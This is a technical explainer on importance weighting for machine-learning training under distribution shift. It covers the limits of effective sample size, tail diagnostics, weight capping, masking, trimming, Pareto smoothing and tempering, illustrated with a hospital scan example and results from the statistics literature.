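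They suggest replacing each weight w_i with |f_i| w_i before applying the formula. The result then depends on f, but it also changes when a constant is added to f, which does not change the true ESS. For the portable share, the formula would count only the portable scans, about 100 in a thousand, when the true ESS is 364.

Even a correct ESS only compares the weighted sample with a sample of some size drawn directly from the target, which may also be too small. Elvira and colleagues illustrate this with identical source and target distributions, so that every weight is 1 and the ESS is exactly n. If the task is to estimate how often a standard normal variable lies more than four standard deviations from its mean, a thousand examples have only a 6% chance of including at least one such case.

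The formula also does not account for whether the examples differ from one another. In the running example, nine scans have weight 1 and the heavy scan has weight 11. If eleven copies of the heavy scan, each with weight 1, replace it, the training loss with normalised weights stays the same, but the ESS rises from 3.1 out of 10 to 20 out of 20. Anyone who corrects a mismatch by repeating examples should therefore add up the weights of the copies and compute the ESS over distinct examples.

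### When unequal weights reduce the variance

The formula cannot exceed n by construction, but unequal weights do not always do harm. The hospital's last finding is one example, and a simpler one is estimating the mean of N(0,1) from a source with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. This source produces more of the extreme values that account for most of the scatter in a direct sample. In a large sample, the true ESS is 116% of n, while the formula gives 66%. Elvira and colleagues use simulations of this kind to reject the common belief that a high ESS proves little but a low one proves failure.

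The sampling method can also raise the true ESS without changing any weight. In another of their experiments, the source and target were the same mixture of three separated normal distributions. Taking exactly a third of the examples from each distribution, instead of leaving the numbers to chance, made the true ESS about seven times the formula's value.

This limitation matters for a method of training neural networks that uses importance sampling to reduce noise. The target here is the training set itself, with every example counting equally. The program deliberately draws some examples more often and multiplies each gradient by

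r_i = (1/M) / p_i

where M is the size of the training set and p_i is the probability of drawing example i. The average gradient stays the same for any choice of p_i, but its variance does not. A known result, which Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, credits to Alain and colleagues, is that the total variance is lowest when p_i is proportional to the length of example i's gradient.

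In a toy case with ten examples and a single parameter, nine gradients are 1 and the tenth is 11, so their average is 2. Drawing examples uniformly gives a variance of 9 per draw. If examples are instead drawn in proportion to their gradients, the large one has probability 11/20 and weight 2/11, while each small one has probability 1/20 and weight 2. Every weighted gradient is then exactly 2, so the variance is zero, but the usual formula still gives an ESS fraction of 55%.

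Real gradients have many components that point in different directions, so some variance remains. Kutsuna measures the gain with an effective minibatch size, the number of uniformly drawn examples that would give a gradient with the same total variance:

N_ems = N · V_uniform / V_weighted

Here N is the actual minibatch size, and each V is the variance of a single draw, summed over all the parameters. Both can be estimated from the same weighted minibatch. With g for an example's gradient, ḡ for the average gradient, and averages over the draws actually made,

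V_weighted = E[r² ‖g‖²] − ‖ḡ‖²

V_uniform = E[r ‖g‖²] − ‖ḡ‖²

This is essentially Kong's original ratio with the gradient in place of f, and it can exceed N. To save time, Kutsuna uses the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs instead of all its parameters, which slightly overestimates N_ems.

Kutsuna tested the measure by training two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing. The first used importance sampling with minibatches of 128 for 25,000 updates, and Kutsuna recorded N_ems at each update. The second used uniform sampling, with its minibatch size at each update set to the recorded N_ems and its learning rate adjusted to match. Training loss and test error followed nearly the same curves in the two runs, and both runs did better than uniform sampling with a fixed minibatch size of 128.

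The same calculation works for weights that correct a mismatch. With w in place of r, it compares the noise of the weighted gradient with that of a gradient from the target distribution. This comparison is closer to what matters in training than the weight-only formula, but it requires the gradient length for each example. Like the formula, it can use only the examples in the sample.

### What the sample never reached

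If the source is N(0,1), the target is N(5,1) and there are 100 examples, the population ESS is 100 × exp(−25), or about one billionth of an example. About 84% of the target lies above 4, but the chance that any of the 100 examples does is only 0.3%. The ESS computed from the sample is still at least 1, because the normalised weights add up to one whatever the sample contains.

An effective sample size (ESS) near 1 at least gives a warning, but the ESS can be high even when the sample misses a whole group of examples, if the rest have similar weights. For example, 35% of ten-scan draws from the hospital's archive contain no portable scans. In those draws, every importance weight p/q is 0.5 and the ESS is 10, the maximum, even though portable scans make up 55% of the target.

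Chatterjee and Diaconis give a more extreme example. The source picks one of N points with equal probability, while the target gives just over half of its probability to the last point and divides the rest equally among the others. The weight is (N + 1)/2 on the last point and 1/2 on every other point. With a million points and a thousand examples, the sample misses the last point 99.9% of the time. Every sampled weight is then 1/2, so the ESS is a thousand out of a thousand.

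Normalising the weights removes useful evidence in both cases. Correct importance weights average 1 under the source, but the weights in these samples average 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights exactly, not just up to a constant factor, can check this average before normalising. An average well below 1 suggests that the sample lacks part of the target. The check is weaker with an estimated density ratio, because the estimation method may have forced the average to 1.

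### A variance test that passes too early

Another common check estimates the variance of the weighted average from the sample and accepts the result once that estimate is small enough. For unnormalised weights, the estimated variance is

V̂ = (1/n²) Σ w_i² f_i² − (weighted estimate)² / n

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size n, at most ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + 1/ε³), at which V̂ is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same n works for every source, every target and every f whose average square under the target is at most 1. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, depending on how far apart the source and target are. For a sufficiently hard problem, the test will therefore probably pass long before the estimate is accurate.

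The theorem establishes a principle but does not give a practical warning level, because at ε = 0.1 the limit on n is about 2 × 10^303, and Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a much smaller number would do. A small estimated variance V̂ is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, and their example of the fair and biased coins shows the problem at realistic sample sizes. Take f = 1, so that the correct answer is 1. In a small sample almost every weight is close to zero, so the estimate and V̂ are both close to zero, and the estimate passes the test despite being almost entirely wrong.

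Their proof covers only this unnormalised variance. They suspect that normalised diagnostics, including the ESS, may have the same flaw, but they have not proved it. They also expect estimates of the KL divergence to have this flaw, since those estimates depend on the same weighted sample.

As an alternative, they propose q_n, the largest weight's share of the total, max w_i / Σ w_i, averaged over many samples of size n. If q_n is below a threshold such as 0.01, they accept n as large enough. The share always lies between 0 and 1, so simulation can estimate its average to any accuracy, even when the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

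Under the exp(KL) rule, when n is well below exp(KL), most of the target lies where weights are larger than any in the sample. The sample's total weight then comes mainly from examples whose weights are near the sample's maximum, so the largest weight makes up a sizeable part of the total. In the coin example, q_n computed from 500 repeated samples at each size correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. Chatterjee and Diaconis also tried q_n on Donald Knuth's problem of random paths that never cross themselves on a 10-by-10 grid. It was still above 0.2 at a thousand paths, began to get small at around ten thousand, and was tiny at a hundred thousand.

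They prove that q_n, the expected largest share of the total weight, must become small whenever the estimate becomes accurate. A small q_n guarantees an accurate estimate only under certain conditions. In their million-point example, a thousand equal weights give a largest share of 0.001, yet the estimate is inaccurate. The method also needs repeated samples. A fixed dataset provides only one largest share, but a training run that keeps drawing new batches can average the largest share across them to test whether the batch size is adequate.

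### The shape of the tail

A single ESS value also cannot show whether the weights have infinite variance, because the average squared weight in any finite sample is finite even when its population value is not. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give an example with two exponential distributions whose rates differ by a factor of three. In 100 simulated runs, estimates using the raw weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

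Their diagnostic looks at how quickly the largest weights become rare. Above a high threshold u, the tails of most standard distributions come to resemble the generalised Pareto distribution, for which

P(w > u + y | w > u) = (1 + k y/σ)^(−1/k)

The number σ sets the scale and k sets the shape. When k is positive, the probability falls off as y^(−1/k) for large y, so the average of w^r is finite only if r is less than 1/k. The variance is therefore infinite when k ≥ 1/2, and the mean is also infinite when k ≥ 1.

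To estimate k, Vehtari and colleagues fit this distribution to the largest n/5 or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer, so they use 20 weights out of 100, or 300 out of 10,000. They also pull the estimate, written k̂, slightly towards 0.5 to make it more stable in small samples. Pareto smoothing uses the same fit to replace the largest weights with less erratic values.

For example, if the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(0,s²) with s² above 1, the tail of the weights has k = 1 − 1/s².

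| k | What Vehtari and colleagues report | Target variance s² |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable estimates, even with raw weights | Below 1.5 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but raw weights do much worse near 1/2 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, but useful estimates after smoothing | 2 to 3.3 |
| Above 0.7 | Impractically slow convergence and unreliable error estimates | Above 3.3 |

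The journal version, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, made the threshold depend on the sample size. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) applies it in this form:

k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7)

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 examples, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. It is capped at 0.7 because the required sample size grows rapidly with k. Solving the first expression for n gives a minimum of 10^(1/(1−k)) examples, which is about 2,200 at k = 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9.

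Exact importance weights have a mean of 1, so their true k cannot be above 1, but estimates above 1 still occur and are informative. For the target N(5,1), every power of the weight has a finite average and the true k is 0, but this shows only in enormous samples. Over the range that a hundred examples cover, the weights rise so steeply that the fitted k̂ is well above 1. Vehtari (2022), in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates*, therefore presents k̂ as a guide to how an estimate behaves at the actual sample size, and lists stochastic optimisation among its uses.

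The diagnostic can also take f into account. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second fit to the products w f, or to w √(1 + f²) if f can be zero. In training, the length of the gradient could serve as f, and the fit would then detect a moderately weighted example with a very large gradient.

*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of approximate methods for Bayesian regression, notes that k̂ tends to rise with the number of dimensions and that a high value does not always make an approximation useless. A low k̂ can mislead too, because weights with a fixed maximum can be concentrated without having a heavy tail. If portable scans make up 1% of the hospital's archive, no weight exceeds 55 and the variance is finite, yet the population ESS fraction is only 3.3%. The ESS reflects this concentration once the sample includes some portable scans. If it includes none, all the weights are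 equal, and neither the ESS nor the tail fit can show that portable scans are missing.

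## What does capping or discarding large weights do?

The simplest remedy for weight concentration is to limit the largest weights. Capping replaces every weight above a fixed value c by c and leaves the others alone:

w′ = min(w, c)

Capping the weights at c = 3 reduces the running example's weight of 11 to 3 and leaves the nine weights of 1 unchanged. The total falls from 20 to 12, so the portable scan's share falls from 55% to 3/12, or 25%. The effective sample size (ESS) rises from 3.1 to 12²/(9 + 9) = 8. However, capping introduces bias, because the hospital's true portable share is 55%.

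### The trade-off between bias and variance

Let f be a quantity that stays between −B and B, and write M for the average squared weight E_q[w²], which equals 1 + χ². The capped estimate is (1/n) Σ min(w_i, c) f_i, and its variance is at most the average square of one term, divided by n. The square of a capped weight is at most w², which averages M. It is also at most c·w, which averages c, because importance weights average 1. Therefore

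variance ≤ B² min(c, M) / n

The bias comes from the excess w − c that the cap removes from each weight above c, so it is at most B times the average excess, E_q[max(w − c, 0)]. Since (w − 2c)² cannot be negative, 4c(w − c) is at most w², and so

|bias| ≤ B M / (4c)

With a fixed cap, a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. If the cap c grows as √n, the bound on the squared bias is B²M²/(16n), which shrinks as 1/n, like the variance. If c grows more slowly, the bound shrinks more slowly than 1/n and eventually exceeds the variance.

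The average excess is also the share of the target distribution that the cap removes, and it can be tiny or large. Take a source N(0,1) and a target N(0,2), where the weights have infinite variance. With a thousand examples, a cap of √1000, about 32, removes only 0.3% of the target and reduces the average squared weight from infinity to 1.65. The cap does more harm in the hospital example if portable scans make up 1% of the archive and each has a weight of 55. It then removes 23% of the target, all of it portable scans, and the typical error of the unnormalised estimate of the portable share rises from 17 percentage points to 25. A cap therefore works well when the largest weights belong to rare outliers, but not when they belong to a whole group that makes up much of the target.

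### How high should the cap be?

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) studies a cap c that rises with the sample size n. The variance bound c·E_p[f²]/n holds even when M is infinite, and the bias disappears as c grows. The estimate therefore converges to the right value as long as c goes to infinity more slowly than n. Without a cap, there is no such guarantee on the estimate's mean squared error.

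The best rate depends on the tail of the weights. Suppose that the tail has the Pareto shape k, with k between 1/2 and 1, so that the variance is infinite. Ionides's calculation then gives a bias of order c^(−(1−k)/k) and a variance of order c^((2k−1)/k)/n. Balancing the squared bias against the variance gives

c of order n^k

Heavier tails thus call for a higher cap, which Ionides finds slightly strange. This is because a heavier tail contains more of the target, so cutting it adds more bias. When the variance is finite, a cap of order √n keeps the usual 1/n rate and improves slightly on uncapped weights. Ionides recommends √n as a general choice because k is rarely known and a lower power of n risks losing the 1/n rate.

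A small experiment in the same article used a normal target with standard deviation 1 and a narrower normal source. With a thousand draws, the error of the uncapped estimate grew without limit as the source's standard deviation fell towards 0.71, while a cap of √n stayed close to the best possible cap. Ionides then fixed the source's standard deviation at 0.75 and varied the sample size. A cap of n^0.25 did badly in large samples because of its bias, and a cap of n^0.75 reduced the variance too little.

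Ionides also proposes choosing the cap from the data. For each candidate c, the method estimates the bias from the excess that the cap would remove,

b̂(c) = −(1/n) Σ max(w_i − c, 0) f_i

and then minimises an estimate of the mean squared error,

b̂(c)² − (estimated variance of b̂) + (estimated variance of the capped estimate)

The subtraction is necessary because the square of a noisy bias estimate is too large on average. In a model of cholera outbreaks, both this method and the √n cap came close to the best fixed cap. But b̂ relies on the same few large weights that make the original estimate unreliable. Ionides acknowledges that capping makes the most difference where its bias is hardest to estimate.

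For training, the bias may matter less than these formulas suggest. Ionides points out that when we want the parameters that maximise an estimated function, bias does little harm if it varies slowly with the parameters. A cap that lowered every candidate model's loss by the same amount would not change which model has the lowest loss. A cap can change the ranking if it lowers some models' losses more than others, for example when one model reads portable scans much better than another.

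A related method caps the product w f instead of the weight. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) uses the data to choose a cap between no cap, which gives an unbiased estimate, and a cap of zero, which always gives an estimate of zero. Capping the product also limits the influence of an example with a moderate weight and a huge loss. Ionides prefers to cap the weight alone, because extreme values of f can contribute much of the true average.

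### Masking

Masking gives weight zero to every example whose weight exceeds the threshold:

w′ = w if w ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

Discarding weights above 3 removes the running example's only portable scan. The nine fixed scans that remain have equal weights, so the ESS is 9, higher than the 8 that capping achieves. But the model then learns nothing about portable machines, which take 55% of the hospital's scans. Anyone comparing the two methods by ESS alone would wrongly choose discarding here.

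Masking satisfies the same variance bound as capping, because w² is at most c·w for every weight that remains. Its bias can be much larger, because it removes all the probability that the target gives to examples with weights above c. That probability is at most M/c by Markov's inequality, so the bias is at most B M/c, which is four times the bound for capping.

A mask is also discontinuous. At a threshold of 3, an example with weight 2.9 counts almost three times as much as an ordinary one, but an example with weight 3.1 is discarded. If the weights are estimates, a small error can therefore remove or restore an example. A cap has no such jump, and Ionides suggests an even smoother version that changes gradually from w to c as the weight passes the threshold.

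Masking makes more sense than capping when a very large weight is probably the result of an error. Huang, Smola and colleagues warn in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in estimating the source density can produce large weights. Capping would leave such an example with the maximum weight, while masking removes it. But the threshold cannot distinguish a faulty weight from a correct weight on a rare but important example. Reinforcement learning for language models uses both caps and masks on policy ratios.

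### Trimming and the change of population

Researchers who estimate treatment effects from observational data also discard examples with extreme weights, a practice they call trimming. The propensity score e is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. To estimate the average effect for everyone, researchers give each treated person weight 1/e and each untreated person weight 1/(1 − e). Some weights become large when nearly everyone with certain characteristics receives the treatment, or almost no one does.

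Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, asked which group of people allows the most precise estimate of an average effect. If outcomes have the same variance σ² for everyone, each type of person contributes in proportion to

σ² (1/e + 1/(1 − e)) = σ² / (e(1 − e))

Suppose a study of N people has two groups of equal size. Half of the first group receives the treatment, but only 1% of the second does. The estimate of the treatment effect for everyone has a variance of about 52.5 σ²/N, while the estimate for the first group alone has a variance of 8 σ²/N. Discarding the second group makes the estimate far more precise, but it then describes the effect on the first group only.

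Under these assumptions, minimising the variance means dropping everyone whose propensity score lies outside some range [a, 1 − a]. Crump and colleagues found that [0.1, 0.9], which keeps every remaining weight at or below 10, is close to the best range for many distributions. Their published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), keeps the rule.

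On a well-known dataset about a job-training programme, their method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 observations. They calculated that the variance fell to 1/160,000 of its original value, because most of the untreated people in the data were very different from those who took part. They do not present the result as an estimate for the original population, and the title of the 2006 paper makes the change plain. The method selects people by their characteristics and treatment, not their outcomes, so a researcher cannot use it to pick a favourable result. Anyone can also check whether a particular person belongs to the group that the estimate covers.

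They also derive a gradual alternative, which counts each type of person in proportion to e(1 − e). A treated person gets a weight of 1 − e and an untreated person gets a weight of e, so no weight can exceed 1. This also shifts the target towards people who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated.

Trimming causes problems when researchers still claim to estimate the original average. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, studied estimators that combine a treatment model with an outcome model and stay consistent if either is right, a protection that trimming removes. In simulations with a correct treatment model and a wrong outcome model, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time without trimming, 71% after dropping untreated people with propensity scores above 0.95, and 34% with a limit of 0.90.

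Leaving extreme weights alone can be just as bad. In data on American 401(k) retirement accounts, the standard estimate was that participating reduces a household's net financial assets by $13,042. Two observations, with effective weights of about 31 and 98, dominated that result. Ma and colleagues trim such observations, then add back an estimate of their contribution. To get this estimate, they fit a low-degree polynomial to the observations near the edge of the propensity range and extrapolate to the edge. This changed the 401(k) estimate to a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research, and in the simulations described above their intervals again contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. The correction depends on the fitted pattern continuing smoothly into the region where data are scarce.

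### Pareto smoothing

A cap gives all the largest weights the same value. Pareto smoothing keeps their order and replaces them with the values that a typical sample from the same tail would contain. Vehtari and colleagues apply it to the raw weights before normalising:

1. Take the m largest weights, chosen as for the k̂ diagnostic. The next weight down is the threshold u.
2. Fit the generalised Pareto distribution to them, as before, to get σ and k.
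3. Replace the j-th smallest of these m weights by

 u + (σ/k) · [ (1 − (j − ½)/m)^(−k) − 1 ]

4. If any new value exceeds the largest original weight, reduce it to that weight.

The formula in step 3 approximates the expected order statistics, which are the average values of m draws from the fitted distribution when each set of draws is ranked from smallest to largest. With 100 weights, m = 20. If u = 3 and the fit gives σ = 2 and k = 0.5, the three largest weights become 24.3, 13.6 and 10.3. If they were originally 60, 12 and 11, the largest falls by more than half and the second rises slightly.

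Smoothing works even when the weights have infinite variance, provided their mean is finite. For an idealised version in which σ and k are fixed in advance, Vehtari and colleagues prove that the smoothed estimate converges and that its variance goes to zero. The largest smoothed weight grows roughly as n^k, the same rate as Ionides's best cap for a heavy tail, so smoothing acts much like a cap set according to the measured tail. At k = 0.7, their approximations imply that a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 4, compared with 2.7 for a cap of √n.

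The √n cap has another weakness when the weights are known only up to a constant factor. The cap must then be √n times the average weight, so a single enormous weight raises the cap. If 99 weights are 1 and the last is 10,000, the cap is about 1,010, and the largest weight still makes up 91% of the total after capping.

Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods on exponential distributions, with 1,000 simulations per setting. Smoothing always had a lower error than raw weights. The √n cap did slightly better than smoothing only at intermediate sample sizes with k near 0.5, where √n is the ideal cap height. In a separate test with Pareto-distributed weights, the cap and smoothing had similar errors until k reached about 0.65.

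Error estimates become unreliable above k = 0.7 because the bias of the smoothed estimate then outweighs its variance. Vehtari and colleagues encountered this problem in cross-validation, which predicts each data point from a model fitted to the others. For each of 105 proteins, they reweighted a single fit instead of refitting the model for every omitted tumour sample. The estimated k exceeded 0.7 for 352 omissions in models with normally distributed errors and for 53 in models that tolerate outliers better. Refitting the models for all of these cases took 42 hours, while the reweighting had taken less than a minute.

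Smoothing also cannot supply examples that the sample lacks. In another test, the target was a normal distribution and the source a slightly heavier-tailed one, so the weights had a maximum and a finite variance in any number of dimensions. With 128 dimensions, all but a few of 10,000 draws had weights of practically zero. With 1,024 dimensions, the theoretical maximum was about 2 × 10^77, far above any weight in the sample. The estimated k correctly signaled a problem by rising well above 0.7, but replacing the largest weights with smoothed values could not fix the estimate.

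The method needs enough distinct large weights to fit a tail. The running example has only two distinct weights, 11 and 1, and the hospital's weights take only two values however large the archive is. Vehtari and colleagues discuss a simpler method by Míguez, which replaces the largest weights with their average. This preserves the total weight but can move it to the wrong examples. In the running example, averaging the two largest weights gives the portable scan and one arbitrarily chosen fixed scan a weight of 6 each.

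Later work applies Pareto smoothing in other settings. *Differentiable Pareto-Smoothed Weighting for High-Dimensional Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2024) applies it to inverse propensity weights, in a form that allows gradients to be computed through the smoothing during training. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters.

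### Capping before or after normalising

Capping raw weights can give a different result from capping normalised ones. In the running example, capping the raw weights at 3 and then normalising gives the portable scan 25% of the total. If the program instead normalises first, the portable scan has a weight of 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. Capping at 0.25 then reduces the total to 0.70, and normalising again raises the portable scan's share to 0.25/0.70, or 36%, well above the intended limit.

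Capping after normalising also makes an example's treatment depend on the rest of its batch. In the running example, the raw weights add up to 20, so a limit of 0.25 corresponds to a raw cap of 5. In a batch with two portable scans and eight fixed ones, they add up to 30, so the same limit corresponds to a raw cap of 7.5. A cap on raw weights gives identical scans the same raw weight in every batch, but it does not guarantee a maximum share of the total weight. For example, in a batch of one portable scan and two fixed ones, a raw cap of 3 leaves the portable scan with 60% of the total.

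If the program caps the raw weights but still divides by the old total of 20, the new weights add up to only 0.6. The portable scan then contributes 15% of a full-strength gradient and the fixed scans together contribute 45%, so the cap makes every update smaller as well as changing the balance between scans. Ionides advises applying the cap to both the numerator and the denominator of a normalised estimate, which avoids this shrinkage.

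### Weights with a built-in maximum

A method that estimates the weights can include the cap in the estimation, as Huang and colleagues do in kernel mean matching. They have n source examples and n′ unlabelled examples from the target, and a function Φ that describes each input x by a long list of features. They choose the weights that minimise the mismatch between the weighted source averages and the target averages,

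‖ (1/n) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n′) Σ Φ(x′_j) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ w_max and |Σ w_i − n| ≤ nε. The constraints limit each weight and keep the average weight within ε of 1. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve efficiently. Some worst-case training objectives also limit each weight in this way.

Kernel mean matching sets all the weights together, so the others can adjust when one reaches its limit. Suppose scan type is the only feature, and scale the running example's weights to average 1, which gives 0.5 for each of the nine fixed scans and 5.5 for the portable scan. With w_max = 3, an ordinary cap followed by normalising gives the portable scan 3/7.5, or 40%, of the total weight. Kernel mean matching with ε = 0 must keep the total at 10, so it raises the fixed scans to 7/9 each and the portable scan gets 30%. With the total fixed at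 n, no example's share can exceed w_max/n. If ε is at least 0.25, the fixed scans can stay at 0.5, and the result is the same as with the ordinary cap.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with the correct weights, the mismatch between the two averages is at most a multiple of √(w_max²/n + 1/n′). In this bound, the n source examples count as n/w_max². A thousand scans with a largest weight of 5.5 would count as 33, compared with a large-sample ESS of 308. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for every weight being as large as the maximum.

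Their experiments on real data provide little evidence about the effect of the cap. They set w_max to 1,000 and ε to 1 − 1/√n, which limits the total weight to 2n − √n. With fewer than about 510 training examples, that total is below 1,000, so no single weight could reach the cap. They trained on at most half of the 699 records in their breast-cancer dataset, so the cap had no effect there. On that dataset, kernel mean matching beat unweighted training and often matched or beat weights based on the true selection probabilities.

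## What do flattening the weights and mixing them with uniform weights do?

A cap changes only the weights above it. Tempering changes all of them, by raising each weight to a power a between 0 and 1:

w′ = w^a

Flattening raises each weight to an exponent. An exponent of 1 leaves the weights as they are, and an exponent of 0 makes them all equal. Kimura and Hino credit this method to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift.

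In the running example, an exponent of one half reduces the portable scan's weight from 11 to √11, or about 3.3, and leaves the nine weights of 1 unchanged. The effective sample size (ESS) rises from 3.1 to 7.6, and the scan's share of the total weight falls from 55% to 27%.

### The distribution that tempered weights serve

Tempered weights are wrong for the target p, but they are exactly right for another distribution. Multiplying a tempered weight by the source probability gives

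w^a · q = (p/q)^a · q = p^a q^(1−a)

Let Z_a be the sum of p^a q^(1−a) over all possible examples, and define

p_a = p^a q^(1−a) / Z_a

Then w^a / Z_a = p_a / q, which is the importance weight for the target p_a. Normalising the weights cancels Z_a, so training with normalised tempered weights is ordinary importance weighting towards p_a. The target p_a moves from q to p as a rises from 0 to 1. For the hospital at a = 1/2, p_a is proportional to √(0.55 × 0.10) = 0.235 for portable scans and √(0.45 × 0.90) = 0.636 for fixed ones. Portable scans therefore make up 27% of p_a, the same share as in the weighted sample.

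With this identity, the hospital can assess the bias by asking whether a model trained for a hospital with 27% portable scans would be good enough.

Tempering also shrinks errors in the weights. If an estimated density ratio is too large by a factor of four, its square root is too large by only a factor of two.

### Why bisection finds the exponent

The ESS never increases as the exponent rises. To see why, let A(a) = log Σ w_i^a, where the sum covers the examples with positive weight. The ESS of the tempered weights is (Σ w_i^a)² / Σ w_i^(2a), so

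log ESS = 2A(a) − A(2a)

and its slope is 2[A′(a) − A′(2a)]. The derivative

A′(a) = Σ w_i^a log w_i / Σ w_i^a

is an average of the log weights in which example i counts in proportion to w_i^a. A higher exponent gives the heavier examples more say in this average, so the average cannot fall. (Its own derivative is the variance of the log weights under the same proportions, which is never negative.) Since 2a is at least a, A′(2a) is at least A′(a), and the slope is never positive.

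A program can therefore find the exponent for any chosen ESS, m, by repeatedly halving an interval:

1. If the original weights already have an ESS of at least m, use a = 1.
2. Otherwise, set low = 0 and high = 1.
3. Let a be the midpoint of low and high, and compute the ESS of the weights w_i^a.
4. If that ESS is at least m, set low = a. If not, set high = a.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about twenty times, then use low.

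Twenty halvings find the exponent to within a millionth, and the search needs only the weights, not the losses or gradients. It fails only if m exceeds the number of examples with positive weight. Working with log weights and subtracting the largest one before taking exponentials avoids numerical overflow.

Suppose the hospital wants an ESS of 8. The first midpoint, 0.5, gives 7.6, which is too low. The next, 0.25, gives 9.5, and 0.375 gives 8.7. The search converges to 0.458, where the weight of 11 becomes 3. A cap of 3 produced the same weights because, with only two distinct weights, the example has only one way to reach an ESS of 8.

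Two papers from 2019 set the exponent in this way. In *Locally Optimized Random Forests*, Coleman, Kaufeld and colleagues (2019) wanted to forecast a hurricane's power outages from data on earlier storms. An unweighted random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did badly on unusual storms. Its 80% prediction intervals contained the actual outages in 89% of the counties affected by Hurricane Matthew, but in only 37% for Hurricane Irma. They therefore weighted the earlier data by an estimated density ratio and solved numerically for the exponent that gives a preset ESS. They preferred this to choosing the exponent by validation, which would itself rely on the untempered weights.

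Finke and Thiéry (2019), in *On importance-weighted autoencoders*, train networks to guess the hidden variables behind an observation, weighting K guesses by how well they fit. They describe using bisection to find the largest exponent up to 1 that keeps the ESS at or above ηK, for a chosen fraction η. In simulations with η = 0.8, tempering seemed to help most with gradients that square the normalised weights, since squaring concentrates them further. It also helped one method whose gradient becomes zero when a single guess has all the weight, though not in every setting.

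Choosing the exponent separately for each batch gives each batch a slightly different target distribution. With an ESS target of 8, the portable scan in a ten-scan batch gets a weight of 3 if it is the only one, but if there are two, each gets 2.67. The average over many batches does not correspond to a single exponent. Finke and Thiéry suggest a more principled alternative, replacing the target distribution itself with one proportional to p^a q^(1−a).

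### The price of a high ESS

The normal distribution shows how far tempering moves the target. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(m,1), the weight is proportional to exp(mx), so the tempered weight is proportional to exp(amx). That is the weight for a shift of am, and therefore

p_a = N(am, 1)

ESS fraction = exp(−a²m²)

For an ESS fraction of one half, the exponent a and the shift m must satisfy a²m² = log 2, or am = 0.83. With a shift of 2, the exponent is 0.42, and the model is trained for a target centred at 0.83 instead of 2. Only 12% of this tempered target's probability lies above 2, compared with half of the real target's.

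The centre of 0.83 does not depend on m. If the real target moves out to 3 or 10, the exponent falls and the weighted training still fits a target centred at 0.83. A fixed ESS fraction therefore limits how far training can follow the target, and more data does not relax that limit.

If the limit is instead a fixed number of effective examples, the weights can correct the mismatch fully once there is enough data. With ten thousand examples and a shift of 2, requiring an ESS of 500 allows an exponent of 0.87 and a centre of 1.73. Beyond about 27,300 examples, the untempered weights have an ESS of at least 500, so the exponent can be 1.

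Tempering has less of a downside when the problem is a heavy tail. For any exponent a up to one half, the average squared tempered weight is finite, because E_q[w^(2a)] cannot exceed 1. With a source N(0,1) and a target N(0,3), for example, the untempered weights have infinite variance. Taking their square roots raises the population ESS fraction from zero to 87%, but training then targets N(0,1.5) instead of N(0,3).

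### Mixing with uniform weights

Another way to flatten normalised weights is to average them with equal weights:

v′_i = λ v_i + (1 − λ)/n

λ is the share of the original weights in the mix. The mixed weights are correct for the target λp + (1 − λ)q, in which a fraction λ of examples come from the real target and the rest come from the source. Because of this bias, the estimate of any average in a large sample lies a fraction λ of the way from its source value to its target value. With λ = 1/2, the estimate of the hospital's portable share is 32.5%, halfway between the source value of 10% and the target value of 55%.

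The ESS also follows a simple rule. Mixing multiplies each weight's distance from 1/n by λ, so the chi-square distance from equal weights falls by a factor of λ²:

n/ESS′ − 1 = λ² (n/ESS − 1)

In the running example, an equal mix makes the right-hand side 2.25/4 = 0.5625, so the ESS is 10/1.5625 = 6.4. One can also solve the equation directly for the λ that gives a chosen ESS. For example, an ESS of 8 needs λ = 1/3.

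An exponent of one half gives a higher ESS, 7.6, because it cuts the ratio between the heavy scan and a light one from 11 to 3.3, while the equal mix cuts it only to 4.3. In general, tempering raises every ratio between two weights to the power a, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 at a = 1/2. Mixing mainly raises the smallest weights, because it guarantees every example at least (1 − λ)/n of the total weight. The largest weight keeps at least a fraction λ of its former share. If one example in a thousand holds practically all the weight, an equal mix leaves it with half, and the ESS is only about 4.

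Tempering and mixing differ most clearly on examples with zero weight. If the hospital has retired a type of scanner, its old scans have weight 0, and tempering keeps them at 0, while mixing brings them back into training.

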